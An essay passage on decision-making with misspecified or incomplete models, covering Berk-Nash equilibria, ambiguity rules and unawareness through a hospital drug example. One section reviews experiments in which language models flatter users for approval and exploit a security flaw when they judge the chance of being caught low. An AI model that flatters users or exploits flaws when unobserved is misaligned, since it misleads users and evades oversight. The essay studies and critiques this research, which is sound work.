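Errors like the dieter's can occur in medical research, where longevity takes too long to observe, so researchers measure something like blood pressure instead. Ambuehl and colleagues describe work by Eliaz and others on an analyst who assumes that salt affects blood pressure, that blood pressure affects longevity, and that salt and longevity are not otherwise connected. Even if salt and longevity are uncorrelated, the analyst can infer a correlation as high as 0.5. With a long enough chain of intermediate measures, the inferred correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

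Whether people think this way is less clear. Ambuehl and Huang tested the Dieter's Dilemma on people in 2025. Anyone who thinks the supplement works because of the dieter's diagram should also think the supplement makes no difference once the symptom is held fixed, but the subjects' answers were inconsistent with this. Mixtures of several diagrams didn't fit their beliefs either. When the experimenters changed the situation, choices moved in the direction Spiegler's theory predicts, though by much less than it predicts. So behaviour can roughly fit a theory of wrong models even when people's stated beliefs don't.

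### One setting for honesty and agreement

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply Berk-Nash reasoning to language models. They start with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users who are wrong. In their simplest case, an agent either flatters the user or gives an honest correction, and the user approves or doesn't. The agent wants approval. Its picture of the user has a single setting, θ:

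- Chance of approval for flattery: θ
- Chance of approval for honesty: 1 − θ

An agent with this model can't represent a user who likes both honesty and agreement, or neither. It therefore treats any evidence that the user likes one as evidence that they don't like the other.

To see what it will come to believe, note that an approved flattery and a rejected honest answer both have probability θ in this model. The agent treats each as a point for "agreement pays". The best-fitting θ is therefore the share of all its answers that scored such a point. If p_S and p_H are the true chances of approval for flattery and honesty, and π is the share of past answers that flattered, then

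θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

The agent flatters if θ* is above one half. Suppose users really approve 80% of honest answers and 60% of flattering ones. The formula becomes θ* = 0.2 + 0.4π, which is above one half when π is above 75%.

| Past answers that flattered | Learned θ* | Expected approval of flattery | Expected approval of honesty | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 20% | 80% | Honesty |
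| 50% | 0.40 | 40% | 60% | Honesty |
| 75% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 90% | 0.56 | 56% | 44% | Flattery |
| 100% | 0.60 | 60% | 40% | Flattery |

An agent that always flatters expects 60% approval and gets it. It keeps flattering because it wrongly believes honesty would get 40%. An agent that is always honest expects 80% approval, gets it, and stays honest. Both habits are Berk-Nash equilibria, though honesty earns more of the approval the agent wants.

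(Xu and colleagues also give a working test for misspecification, which asks whether there is some act that no setting fits. Their own example would pass as correctly specified, because 0.6 fits flattery exactly and 0.2 fits honesty exactly. The trouble is that no setting fits both.)

Whether an equilibrium exists, and which one, depends on whether each approval rate is above one half:

- If users approve most honest answers and reject most flattery, only honesty sustains itself.
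- If they do the opposite, only flattery does.
- If they approve most answers of both kinds, either habit can last.
- If they reject most answers of both kinds, neither can. With approval rates of 40% for honesty and 20% for flattery, an agent that flatters learns θ* = 0.2 and turns honest. It then learns θ* = 0.6 and goes back to flattery, and so on without end.

Xu and colleagues contrast this with an agent that knows the true rates and picks the better option. The contrast exaggerates the harm done by the wrong model, because an agent can have a model that could represent the true rates without knowing them. An agent with a separate setting for each kind of answer could also flatter forever if it initially believed that users rarely approve of honesty and never tried it. But it could correct this belief by being honest on every tenth question, since it would soon see that users approve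 of 80% of those answers. The agent with one setting would see the same approvals and still prefer flattery, because its θ* would be 0.56. It would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time before its belief favored honesty.

The same mathematics applies to hallucination, where a model produces confident falsehoods, if we replace flattery with fluent but false answers and honesty with accurate ones.

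### What the experiments on language models show

To test the approval model, Xu and colleagues gave language models questions from users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat. The model could agree with the user or correct them, and then randomly received a score of 0 or 1, with a fixed chance of a 1 for each kind of answer. The researchers tried 100 combinations of these chances, running each one ten times with 50 questions in a row. Each new prompt included the last ten answers and scores and an instruction to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score", but the researchers didn't retrain the models. The six models were Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano.

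The results broadly matched the four cases. By the end, the models almost never agreed with the user when scores favoured honesty and penalised agreement, and nearly always agreed when scores did the opposite. They switched between honesty and agreement most often when both usually scored 0. When both usually scored 1, results varied widely, and in some runs the models kept agreeing with the user.

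However, a far simpler agent, with no beliefs about what users like, would show much the same pattern. Suppose it repeats its last answer if that scored 1 and switches if it scored 0. If honesty has a 40% chance of scoring 1 and agreement has a 20% chance, the agent switches about 69% of the time. If the chances are 80% and 60%, it switches about 27% of the time.

The wide variation where both answers usually scored 1 isn't strong evidence of two equilibria either. Agreement scores better in some of those combinations, and honesty scores better in others. An agent that knew the true chances would agree with the user in the first kind and correct the user in the second, so its results would also vary widely.

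Xu and colleagues assumed that training had already taught the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement, without measuring whether it had. They could have asked each model to estimate how likely each kind of answer was to score 1. If the model had only one setting, the two estimates would have to add up to 100%. This would resemble the test that the human subjects failed in the Dieter's Dilemma.

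For deception, the paper uses a different model with a similar structure. The agent can report a security flaw, which always earns 10 points, or exploit it, which earns 100 if nobody notices and loses 100 if someone does. Exploiting is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 0.45

The agent can learn its chance of being caught only within limits set in advance. If its limits are 0 and 10% and it gets caught every time, the closest belief it can adopt is 10%, so it keeps exploiting. If its lower limit is 90%, it never exploits, even if nobody is watching. If its limits lie on either side of 45%, experience can change whether it exploits.

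The researchers set these limits in the prompts. One prompt told the model that it believed the risk was below 10% and rarely updated this belief "even after failures". Another told it that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority, and a third told it to estimate the risk from its results but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. The researchers varied the true risk from 0 to 100% in eleven steps. The models told to be confident exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when getting caught was certain. The models told to be cautious almost never did, even when there was no risk. The rest exploited the flaw less often as the risk rose, but many still sometimes did when the risk was well above 45%.

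This shows that the models followed their instructions despite contrary results, which is useful for prompt writers to know. It doesn't show that the models' beliefs have fixed limits when nobody sets any. The cautious prompt changed both the model's priorities and its estimate of the risk, so we can't tell which change kept it honest.

Xu and colleagues draw much bolder conclusions. They call misalignment a structural necessity, say that their experiments definitively rule out standard equilibrium models, and claim that safety is "a discrete phase determined by the agent's epistemic priors" rather than by the size of rewards. They want engineers to build agents that can't form the beliefs that would justify unsafe acts.

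The theorems describe what an agent will do if it has a particular wrong model, but the experiments don't establish that language models have one. Rewards also still matter. In the sycophancy case, the chances of approval determine which habits can last, and in the deception case, the payoffs set the 45% threshold. If a successful exploit earned 2,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would be about 95%, and an agent that put the risk at 90% would go ahead. To rule this out, an engineer would have to know in advance how much an agent could ever gain. The cautious agent's model is also misspecified whenever the real risk is below 90%, and the agent will then turn down safe and useful opportunities as well as dangerous ones.

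### When does experience correct an omission?

The hospital's agent corrects its mistake once its own results lower its average for B below the 58% recorded for A. It can do this because its model has a separate rate for each drug, and because the old figure for A, though too low, is high enough to make A look worth giving.

A small change in the old doctors' habits would have kept the agent on the wrong drug. If they had given A to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, instead of 80% and 20%, the recorded recovery rates would be 54% for A and 75% for B. The agent would give B and see its average fall towards 55%, but it would never switch, because 55% is still above A's 54%. For as long as it ran, 150 fewer patients in every 1,000 would recover. The agent gets stuck on B when severe cases make up more than 87.5% of the patients who received A, because A's recorded rate is then below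 55%. If the agent gave A to one patient in twenty anyway, it would discover its mistake after roughly 3,000 patients.

Occasional tests work here because the agent can record what it finds, but they don't work for the flatterer. Each approval of an honest answer only slightly adjusts a setting in its model that mostly reflects its flattery.

An agent might do better if it could replace its model when the results make no sense. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes agents that do this. Each agent has beliefs about which causal model is true, and fallback beliefs to adopt if it observes something impossible under its current models. It reaches a steady state when the act it thinks is best produces observations that don't change its beliefs.

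They illustrate this with a story about colonial India, where the Governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. His model includes people hunting snakes but not breeding them. He expects the bounty to eliminate the snakes, which would give him a utility of −1 after paying the hunters, compared with −2 if he does nothing. Instead, people breed cobras to collect the money, some escape, the snake population doubles, and his utility is −5. His model can't explain this, so he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

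In another story, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises. Skipping the ritual once would refute their model, but they never skip it because they believe that would be a disaster.

Both groups would change their minds if they saw the right evidence, but only the Governor's preferred act produces it. The Governor succeeds partly because Halpern and colleagues make the true model his fallback in their example. They prove that, in a world without randomness, an agent always reaches a steady state if the true model is among those it could fall back on, though the tribe shows that this may be the wrong state.

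Surprise is much rarer when outcomes are random. In a third example, an agent chooses between left and right. It is certain that one pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which. In fact, both pay off 50% of the time. If it keeps choosing right, it sees a success rate of 50% and concludes that left is better. It then tries left, sees 50% again, and concludes that right is better. It will switch between them forever. No result is impossible under its models, so it never turns to its fallback beliefs.

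The hospital's agent has the same difficulty, since any number of recoveries is possible whatever the true rate, but a very unlikely result could still alert it to a problem. It expected 70 of its first 100 patients on B to recover, and only about 55 will. If the true rate were 70%, the chance of a result that low would be roughly one in a thousand. An agent that checked its forecasts could notice the problem after 100 patients, while one that only adds new results to its old average needs about 2,000 patients to change drugs.

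The check would be even more useful in the version where the agent never switches, expects 75% and sees 55%. If the records were that wrong about B, the agent has reason to doubt their 54% for A as well, and it would miss this if it only corrected its figure for B. But it can't identify severity as the missing variable just by noticing the failure. That still leaves the separate problem of how the agent should choose once it suspects that something is missing.

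### Is the best available belief a rational one?

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayesian standard of rationality to doctors who consult a prediction program. Suppose the program predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. This may be a reason to treat aggressively if the doctor thinks the program was trained on patients who had little treatment, but it is a reason for palliative care if the doctor thinks those patients had the heaviest treatment available. In simulations, a Bayesian doctor with one wrong belief of this kind could do worse with the program's help than without it, even though the program was a well-specified model and the paper describes the doctor as perfectly rational.

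An agent in a Berk-Nash equilibrium is rational in much the same sense. Of the beliefs it can represent, it holds the one that best fits its results, and it acts on that belief. This requires more than coherence, because the agent has to learn from what it sees. Binmore's coherent roulette player would fail this requirement after enough spins if a better-fitting belief were available.

The standard is still too easy to meet, because it accepts any list of possible beliefs. An engineer could make any agent satisfy it by deleting every belief but one, since the remaining belief would be the best available. Similarly, an agent that can't put the risk of getting caught above 10% meets the standard by believing 10%, even after it is caught ten times in a row. Under that belief, the chance of such a run was one in ten billion. Results like these are evidence against the whole list, and an agent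 that only picks the least bad belief ignores most of what it could learn from them. The same is true of a hospital agent that never asks why so few of its patients on B recovered.

The best-fitting belief also may not be the most useful one on the list. For an agent that always flatters, a θ of 0.6 fits perfectly. A θ of 0.2 fits badly, but it would lead the agent to be honest and raise its approval from 60% to 80%. The agent can therefore handle its data without mistakes, adopt the belief the evidence best supports, and still get a worse result.

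This flatterer is harder to criticise than the others. It expects 60% approval and gets 60%, so checking its forecasts would reveal no error. It also has no reason to try honesty, since by its own model it would learn nothing from honest answers that it couldn't learn from flattering ones. An outsider can say that its list of beliefs is too short, but the agent could discover this only by answering honestly.

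## How should an agent choose when it suspects that its model is incomplete?

Once the hospital's agent notices that B is curing fewer patients than forecast, it has good reason to distrust its model, but it must still prescribe something to the next patient. How it should choose depends on what it suspects. It may think that it has listed every possibility but given them the wrong probabilities, which economists call ambiguity, or that a possibility is missing from its list, which they call unawareness.

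Daniel Ellsberg's two urns, from 1961, are the standard illustration of ambiguity. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black. No single probability explains both preferences, because these people would have to think that red and black each come out of the unknown urn less than half the time. Drechsler argues that this aversion to ambiguity is permissible when the ambiguity is objective and not just the agent's own uncertainty. People who make these bets still know everything that could happen, whereas someone who had never considered that the urn might contain a green ball would be unaware of a possibility.

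### Choosing without exact probabilities

An agent that faces ambiguity can replace its single probability distribution with a set of distributions, K, containing all those it takes seriously. If the hospital's agent makes no assumption about the missing variable, its old records allow any recovery rate from 29% to 79% if everyone takes A, and from 35% to 85% if everyone takes B. (We can set aside the results from its own patients for now.)

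The best-known rule for such cases judges each act by its worst case. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms in 1989:

- Maxmin expected utility: choose the act with the highest value of min over P in K of Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

In standard theory, a preference between two acts should not change if a coin toss might replace both with the same third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third act has a fixed result. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) explains this weaker axiom, called certainty independence. The axiom is weaker because uncertain acts can hedge each other. If you toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from the unknown urn, your chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the mix.

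Under maxmin, the agent chooses B, because B's worst case is 35% and A's is 29%. The Hurwicz criterion is less pessimistic, because it takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. B still scores 6 points higher whatever the weights, because both ranges are 50 points wide.

Minimax regret looks at how much the agent could lose by choosing one option instead of another:

- Minimax regret: choose the act with the lowest value of max over P in K of [best available expected utility under P − expected utility of a under P]

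If the agent gives everyone A, the worst possibility is that A cures 29% and B would have cured 85%, a regret of 56 points. If it gives everyone B, the worst possibility is that B cures 35% and A would have cured 79%, a regret of 44 points. So B is again the better of the two. But the agent can do better by randomising. If it gives B with probability q, its largest regret is (1 − q) × 56 if B is better and q × 44 if A is better. These are equal at q = 0.56, and the largest possible regret is then below 25 points. At the true recovery rates, this policy cures 61.6% of patients, compared with 55% for B alone.

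Some philosophers and statisticians prefer a rule that can leave the choice open:

- Maximality: an act is permissible unless some other act has higher expected utility under every P in K

Since A might be better than B and B might be better than A, maximality permits both.

The cautious rules fail here because they make the same allowance for each drug's unseen results. The cautious agent is less certain of its figures, but it still compares 58% with 70%, the same misleading figures that the trusting agent used.

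A little knowledge about the missing variable is far more useful. Suppose a doctor tells the agent that A mostly went to sicker patients. The agent still has no severity data, but it can now assume that patients who took B would have done at least as well on A as those who took A. That raises the bottom of A's range to 58%. By the same reasoning, patients who took A would have done no better on B than those who took B, which lowers the top of B's range to 70%.

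| Rule | No assumption (A 29–79%, B 35–85%) | A went to sicker patients (A 58–79%, B 35–70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | B | A |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | B | A |
| Minimax regret, no randomising | B | A |
| Minimax regret, randomising | B for 56% of patients | B for 21% of patients |
| Maximality | Either | Either |

### Distrusting a model without abandoning it

Maxmin treats every distribution in K as equally worth worrying about and ignores everything outside it. An agent may instead have a favourite model, Q, and worry less about a possibility the further it lies from Q. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule of this kind, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence as a penalty:

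value(a) = min over P of [expected utility of a under P + λ × D(P ‖ Q)]

One can imagine an opponent who picks the distribution that is worst for the agent but must pay for moving away from Q. A large λ makes this expensive, and the rule approaches ordinary expected utility. A small λ represents strong distrust of the model. Andrews and colleagues give an equivalent formula that removes the need to search for the worst P. For a drug with recovery rate q in the agent's model, it comes to

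value = −λ × ln(1 − q + q × e^(−1/λ))

With λ = 0.5, B scores 0.46 and A scores 0.35. The score rises with q for every λ, so an agent that starts from the figures in the records will prescribe B no matter how much it distrusts them.

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extended this approach to agents that have several models and suspect that all of them are wrong. In its simplest form, the agent calculates an act's penalised value under each model and judges the act by the lowest. Suppose that in one model the recorded rates (58% for A and 70% for B) are correct, and in another A went mainly to severe cases and the true rates are 70% and 55%. With λ = 0.5, A's lowest value is 0.35 and B's is 0.32, so the agent chooses A. But if the agent adds a model in which A went mainly to mild cases and the true rates are 46% and 80%, it chooses B again. The choice therefore depends on which assumptions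 about the missing variable the agent thinks are worth including.

Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches for researchers who trust some parts of a model more than others. In their example, two teams run an experiment, and the researcher trusts only one team's work. Their rule excludes any distribution that conflicts with what the researcher trusts, and penalises the rest according to their distance from the model. They then look for the best estimate of a quantity, such as a drug's effect, when samples are large and errors count by their square. If the researcher trusts nothing in particular, or only certain averages, the best estimate is the standard maximum likelihood estimate, which someone with complete faith in the model would also use. If the researcher also trusts the model about how much those averages vary, the best rule adjusts the standard estimate. They mention independent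 work by Adusumilli that reaches a similar conclusion for choosing treatments when nothing restricts how the model might be wrong.

These results suggest that a general worry about its model often doesn't change what an agent should do, unless the agent can identify where the model is more likely to be wrong. The theory also requires the researcher to choose λ, though Andrews and colleagues study simple rules that perform reasonably well for a range of λ values.

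### What a small trial adds

The hospital could also collect better data by tossing a coin to assign each of the next 100 patients to a drug, so that about 50 take each one. On average, 35 would recover on A and 27 or 28 on B. Chance could still reverse the order, but A would look better about 94% of the time (counting half of any ties), and about 84% of the time with only 20 patients on each drug.

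| Policy for the next 1,000 patients | Expected recoveries |
|---|---|
| B for everyone | 550 |
| Randomise by minimax regret throughout | 616 |
| Trial with 100 patients, then the drug that did better | about 684 |
| A for everyone | 700 |

An agent that randomises by minimax regret is in effect running a trial. After 100 patients, it will have randomly assigned about 56 to B and 44 to A, so if it records the outcomes it can learn which drug works better.

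The agent should not simply add the trial to its old records. The 1,000 old patients outnumber the 100 new ones, so the combined totals would be about 59% for A and 69% for B. B does 12 points better in the records and A does 15 points better on average in the trial, so the trial needs at least 44% of the weight to change the decision, but it has only 9% of the patients. Andrews and colleagues argue that economists usually go too far when they discard all but the data they trust, unless their distrust of the rest is extreme. That holds for the kind of misspecification they study, but in the hospital the old records do more harm than good unless the agent gives them much less weight.

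Even without a trial, the agent can learn something by comparing its own results with the records. Suppose B goes on curing 55% of its patients, and that they resemble the old ones. In the records, B cured 70% of the half who took it. For B to cure 55% of everyone, it must cure only 40% of the kind of patients who used to get A:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

Those patients recovered 58% of the time on A, so A was better for them than B by 18 percentage points. The calculation also shows that they were harder to cure with B than the patients who got B. If they were also harder to cure with A, then A cures at least 58% of patients overall, and every rule in the table above now selects A, even though the agent still doesn't know that the missing variable is severity.

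### Can an agent be too cautious?

A maxmin agent would draw none of these conclusions unless it assumed that patients who are hard to cure with B are also hard to cure with A. Without that assumption, it would learn that B cures 55%, compare this with A's worst case of 29%, and keep prescribing B. It would never switch to A, which the trusting agent at least does eventually.

Maxmin also favours the most common existing choice. If we assume nothing about how other patients would have done on a drug, its worst-case recovery rate is the share of all past patients who took it and recovered. Suppose 10 of 100 patients took a new drug and all recovered, while 90 took an old one and 20 recovered. The worst case is 10% for the new drug and 20% for the old, so an agent using maxmin chooses the old drug. An agent using minimax regret chooses the new one, because its largest possible regret is 20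 percentage points, compared with 80 for the old.

A defender of maxmin can reply that the fault is in the set K, which need not contain every logically possible distribution. An agent that found it absurd that nobody else would recover on the new drug could leave that possibility out. This is a fair reply, but the agent then needs a reason for excluding some distributions and not others. Bradley suggests using how confident the agent is in its various judgements. An agent might be fairly confident that A cures 50% to 75% of patients and almost certain that it cures 29% to 79%. It could use the narrow range for everyday decisions and the wide one when a mistake would be very serious. *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016) challenges caution more directly. It uses the Hurwicz criterion and argues that giving the best and worst cases unequal weight is irrational.

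Minimax regret avoids some of this excessive caution but has its own fault. Suppose an agent that can't randomise is choosing between drugs X and Y, whose recovery rates depend on which strain of a disease is going around.

| | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Largest regret, X or Y | Largest regret with Z added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30% | 80% | 30 | 30 |
| Drug Y | 60% | 55% | 25 | 35 |
| Drug Z | 0% | 90% | – | 60 |

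If only X and Y are available, the agent chooses Y. If someone offers Z as well, it switches to X, even though it would never choose Z and has learned nothing about the disease. This should worry an agent that suspects its list of options is incomplete, because its choice between known options can depend on one it hasn't thought of.

### Planning one thing and doing another

Cautious agents can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a third of patients have strain 1 of an infection, and the rest have strain 2 or 3 in unknown proportions. Drug C cures strains 1 and 3, and drug D cures strains 2 and 3. A maxmin agent prefers D because it is sure to cure two-thirds of patients, while C might cure only one-third.

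Now suppose the laboratory will first test whether the patient has strain 3, which both drugs cure. If the patient has it, the choice of drug makes no difference. If not, the patient has strain 1 or 2, and the chance of strain 1 is at least one-third (and is 100% if strain 2 doesn't occur). The worst-case chance of a cure is now one-third with C and zero with D, so the agent prescribes C. It had planned to prescribe D whatever the test showed, and it abandons that plan after a result that was either irrelevant to the choice or one it had expected to ignore. If the agent foresees this, it will pay to prevent the test, because before the test D has a known two-thirds chance of curing the patient, while C's chance could be as low as one-third.

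One response is to choose a complete plan at the start and follow it. This keeps D, but the agent must then prescribe a drug that looks worse by its own rule at the time. Another response is to enlarge K so that any belief about the test result can be combined with any belief about what comes after it. The agent then chooses C from the beginning and never changes its mind, but it has to ignore good information to do this. It takes seriously the combination in which strain 3 doesn't occur and every patient has strain 1, although it knows that only a third have strain 1.

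Hansen and Sargent's rule doesn't have this problem when the agent has a single model. Andrews and colleagues explain that its penalty, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, is tied to Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, the agent should ignore strain 3 when comparing C with D because both cure it. In their similar example, a researcher first tests whether an experiment followed its protocol. How the researcher ranks two estimators if the experiment passes shouldn't depend on what the researcher would do if it failed. But an agent that also takes the worst case over several models can again plan one thing and do another.

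### Possibilities missing from the list

None of these rules protects an agent against something it has never thought of, such as the painkiller that blocks drug A, because K covers only the possibilities on the agent's list.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take it into account in its decision without further evidence or reflection. Unawareness therefore covers both ideas that nobody has had yet and familiar ones that have slipped someone's mind. In their example, a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth to destroy the prickly pear, a cactus that had invaded Australia. She asks only whether the moth will eat the cactus, which it did in the 1920s. She doesn't consider that it might eat native plants instead, as some other introduced species did.

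An agent that suspects its model is incomplete could add a column to its decision table for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all makes sense if it has to cover every possibility the agent hasn't listed, since the agent would need some grasp of the complete set to know what was left. They also point out that many agents don't suspect anything is missing, so we shouldn't assume that every agent has a catch-all. For agents that do suspect a gap, they propose a more modest catch-all that covers only what the agent thinks it may have left out, and has a probability and a utility like any other column.

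Suppose the hospital is considering a new drug with an expected utility of 0.75 in all the scenarios it can describe, against 0.70 for its usual drug. It puts the probability of some unforeseen effect from the new drug at 5%. If u is the average utility in that case, the new drug is better only if

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × u > 0.70

This means u must be above −0.25, where 0 is a failure to recover and 1 is a recovery. An agent that expects unforeseen effects to be worse than that should keep to its usual drug. It can reach this conclusion without a special rule for caution. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a larger decision of the same kind, whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might favour spraying in every scenario described so far and still reject it because it could have effents nobody has foreseen.

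Karni and Vierø (2016) had already given axioms under which an agent acts as if it had a probability of discovering unknown consequences, and a utility for them even though they might not exist. Neither theory determines what these numbers should be. In the drug example, lowering the probability from 5% to 1% moves the threshold for u from −0.25 to −4.25. Steele and Stefánsson think past experience can help, for instance if the unforeseen effects of major technologies have mostly been harmful. That is reasonable for technologies in general but gives only a rough idea of how a particular drug might surprise us.

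### What to believe after a discovery

When an agent discovers what was missing, Bayes's rule doesn't tell it what to believe, because that rule only moves probability between possibilities already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this situation. If X and Y are old possibilities that can't both be true, P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P⁺ its probability afterwards, then

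P(X) / P(Y) = P⁺(X) / P⁺(Y)

In an example from *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025), an agent thinks the next ball from an urn will be red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4, and some new colour with probability 1/4. It then discovers that there are green balls. It might now give green 1/16 and other new colours 3/16, while red and blue keep their old probabilities. Red is still twice as likely as blue, as reverse Bayesianism requires, but the rule doesn't determine how likely green is.

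Bradley, as quoted by Steele and Stefánsson, similarly held that when an agent's awareness grows, its new probabilities, conditional on the old set of possibilities, should equal its old ones. For example, if learning about green balls tells you nothing about red and blue ones, it seems right to keep the relative probabilities of red and blue unchanged.

However, a discovery often affects how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a man who sees his partner going into his best friend's house after she said she would be working late, and who becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning his surprise birthday party. He hadn't thought of this, and it makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship. The rule would forbid this change. It would also fail in the hospital example.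 Suppose the agent thinks it nine times as likely that B is the better drug as that A is, and then realises that doctors may have chosen drugs according to how ill their patients were. Its confidence in B came from the totals, and it now has a reason to doubt that they show which drug is better. Under the rule, it would have to ignore that reason and keep the ratio at nine to one.

Defenders can divide the change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of severity, with the ratio unchanged, and then reconsiders its evidence and revises the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing seems to prompt the second step. In the hospital, the agent has old records to reread, and these prompt it. But the agent never acts on the beliefs it holds between the two steps, so a rule that governs only those beliefs can't determine which drug it should prescribe.

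Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxed the rule by allowing a discovery to rule out possibilities that the agent had taken seriously. Schipper doubts that an agent should keep its old ratios when the list on which it based them turns out to be defective, and shows that even slight doubt about its starting beliefs can upset those ratios. Suppose an agent has 90% confidence in one set of probabilities and 10% in another, and acts on whichever has more support. After a discovery, there may be ten ways to extend the favourite to the new possibilities, each with 9% support, and only one way to extend its rival, with 10%. The agent then acts on the rival. If it averaged the sets instead of acting on the most probable one, its beliefs would hardly change. Schipper still expects the original rule to be useful in economics, where it simplifies comparisons between people who are aware of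 different things.

Steele and Stefánsson think there is no general rule for how beliefs should change after a discovery, but they defend a rule for agents that expect one. They call it Awareness Reflection. If P₁⁺, P₂⁺ and so on are the beliefs that the agent thinks it might have once it knows more, then its present belief in any claim X should be their average:

P(X) = Σ P(it will hold Pᵢ⁺) × Pᵢ⁺(X)

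An agent that expects to become less confident in a claim when it learns what its model leaves out should already be less confident in that claim. Otherwise, a bookmaker can exploit the difference between its current confidence and the confidence it expects to have. This rule doesn't apply if the agent expects its judgement to get worse, for example because of a mind-altering drug, or if it has no idea what it might come to believe.

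The agent could get such an expectation from other hospitals. Suppose that adding a missing variable to similar records there reversed the ranking of the drugs in three cases out of ten. Unless the agent knows something special about its own records, it should then put the probability that B is better at about 70%, not 90% or more. If it thinks B is better by 12 points in those cases and A by 15 points in the rest, it should still choose B if it has to decide at once, but it should prefer to run a trial first. Over the next 1,000 patients, the trial of 100 described above would lead to about 28 more recoveries, on average, than prescribing B to everyone. The agent can work this out without knowing what is missing or using a special rule for ambiguity.

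### Making commitments with a suspect model

Decisions that are hard to reverse need more care. Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a discount if it agrees to give B to its next 1,000 patients, and the savings would pay for care that leads to 20 extra recoveries. If the hospital doesn't sign and discovers its mistake after 200 patients, it can switch treatments and raise the recovery rate among the remaining 800 by 15 percentage points, which means 120 more recoveries. So it should sign only if it thinks the chance of such a discovery is below 20/120, or one in six.

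Commitments can also help an agent by influencing others. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and one who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) notes that a rational agent may want to bind itself so that others can't exploit it, but may hesitate if it suspects that its model is wrong. He suggests that a theory of such decisions could start from the work on ambiguity and from Hansen and Sargent's work.

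The agenda describes two ways to deal with a list of hypotheses that may be too short. One is to make the list long enough to contain everything important, as in Solomonoff induction, which considers every data-generating process in a very broad computable class. No computer can do this exactly, and the known approximations are still impractical. The other is to start with an incomplete list and add to it by some rule. Clifton thinks this is more promising, but says he knows of no decision theory that takes such additions into account.

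That claim was too strong even in 2020, because Karni and Vierø's 2016 theory covers agents that expect to discover new consequences. Steele and Stefánsson's 2021 book extends the idea to possibilities of any kind. Halpern and colleagues' agents can switch to another causal model after a surprise, but only to one they already held in reserve. An agent can therefore now include in its decision the chance that its list of possibilities will grow. It still has to find the probabilities and utilities itself, and these theories give it little help with commitments meant to influence others.

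Suppose a hospital publicly binds itself never to pay more than $100 for a dose of a drug. The supplier would have asked for $130, but now accepts $100 because asking for more would be pointless. If the hospital's model leaves out a shortage that raises the supplier's costs to $120, the supplier won't sell and the hospital's patients will go without the drug. The hospital could add an exception for shortages if it thought of them in advance. But if it added an exception for anything it hadn't foreseen, the supplier could ask for $130 again and wait for the hospital to decide that something unforeseen had happened.

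## When is it rational to leave a relevant variable out?

An agent can add missing variables to its model, but it can't add them all. Each variable takes work to measure, memory to store and time to use in calculations. Each new yes-or-no variable also doubles the number of groups the agent must tell apart. Ten of them would split the hospital's 1,000 old patients into 1,024 groups, with less than one patient per group on average.

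Even consistency becomes too expensive as a model grows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which an agent checks 140 independent beliefs for contradictions. It faces about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases, which would keep an extremely fast computer busy for 20 billion years. (The article describes these cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

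Since every agent has to omit something, we need a way to tell sensible omissions from careless ones.

### The cost in data

Suppose a clinic has treated 25 younger patients and 25 older ones, and about half of each group recovered. It wants to estimate the recovery rate for each group. It can use each group's own results, or it can ignore age and use one figure for all 50 patients. If n is the number of patients in each group and d is the true difference between the two rates, the average squared errors are roughly:

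- Separate estimates: 0.25/n
- One pooled estimate: 0.25/(2n) + d²/4

Pooling halves the error due to chance, because it uses twice as many patients. But the pooled figure aims at the midpoint between the two rates, so it is off by d/2 for each group. Pooling is more accurate if

d < √(0.5/n)

The limit is about 14 percentage points with 25 patients in each group and about 1.4 points with 2,500. So a clinic with few records may be right to ignore a real difference of 10 points between young and old patients, but a clinic with many records would be wrong to. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off.

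This excuse doesn't apply to the hospital's agent. If it used the severity column, it could estimate each drug's overall recovery rate to within two or three percentage points from its 1,000 records. Its confounded totals are off by 12 points for A and 15 for B. The clinic's pooled figure is at least right for the two groups combined.

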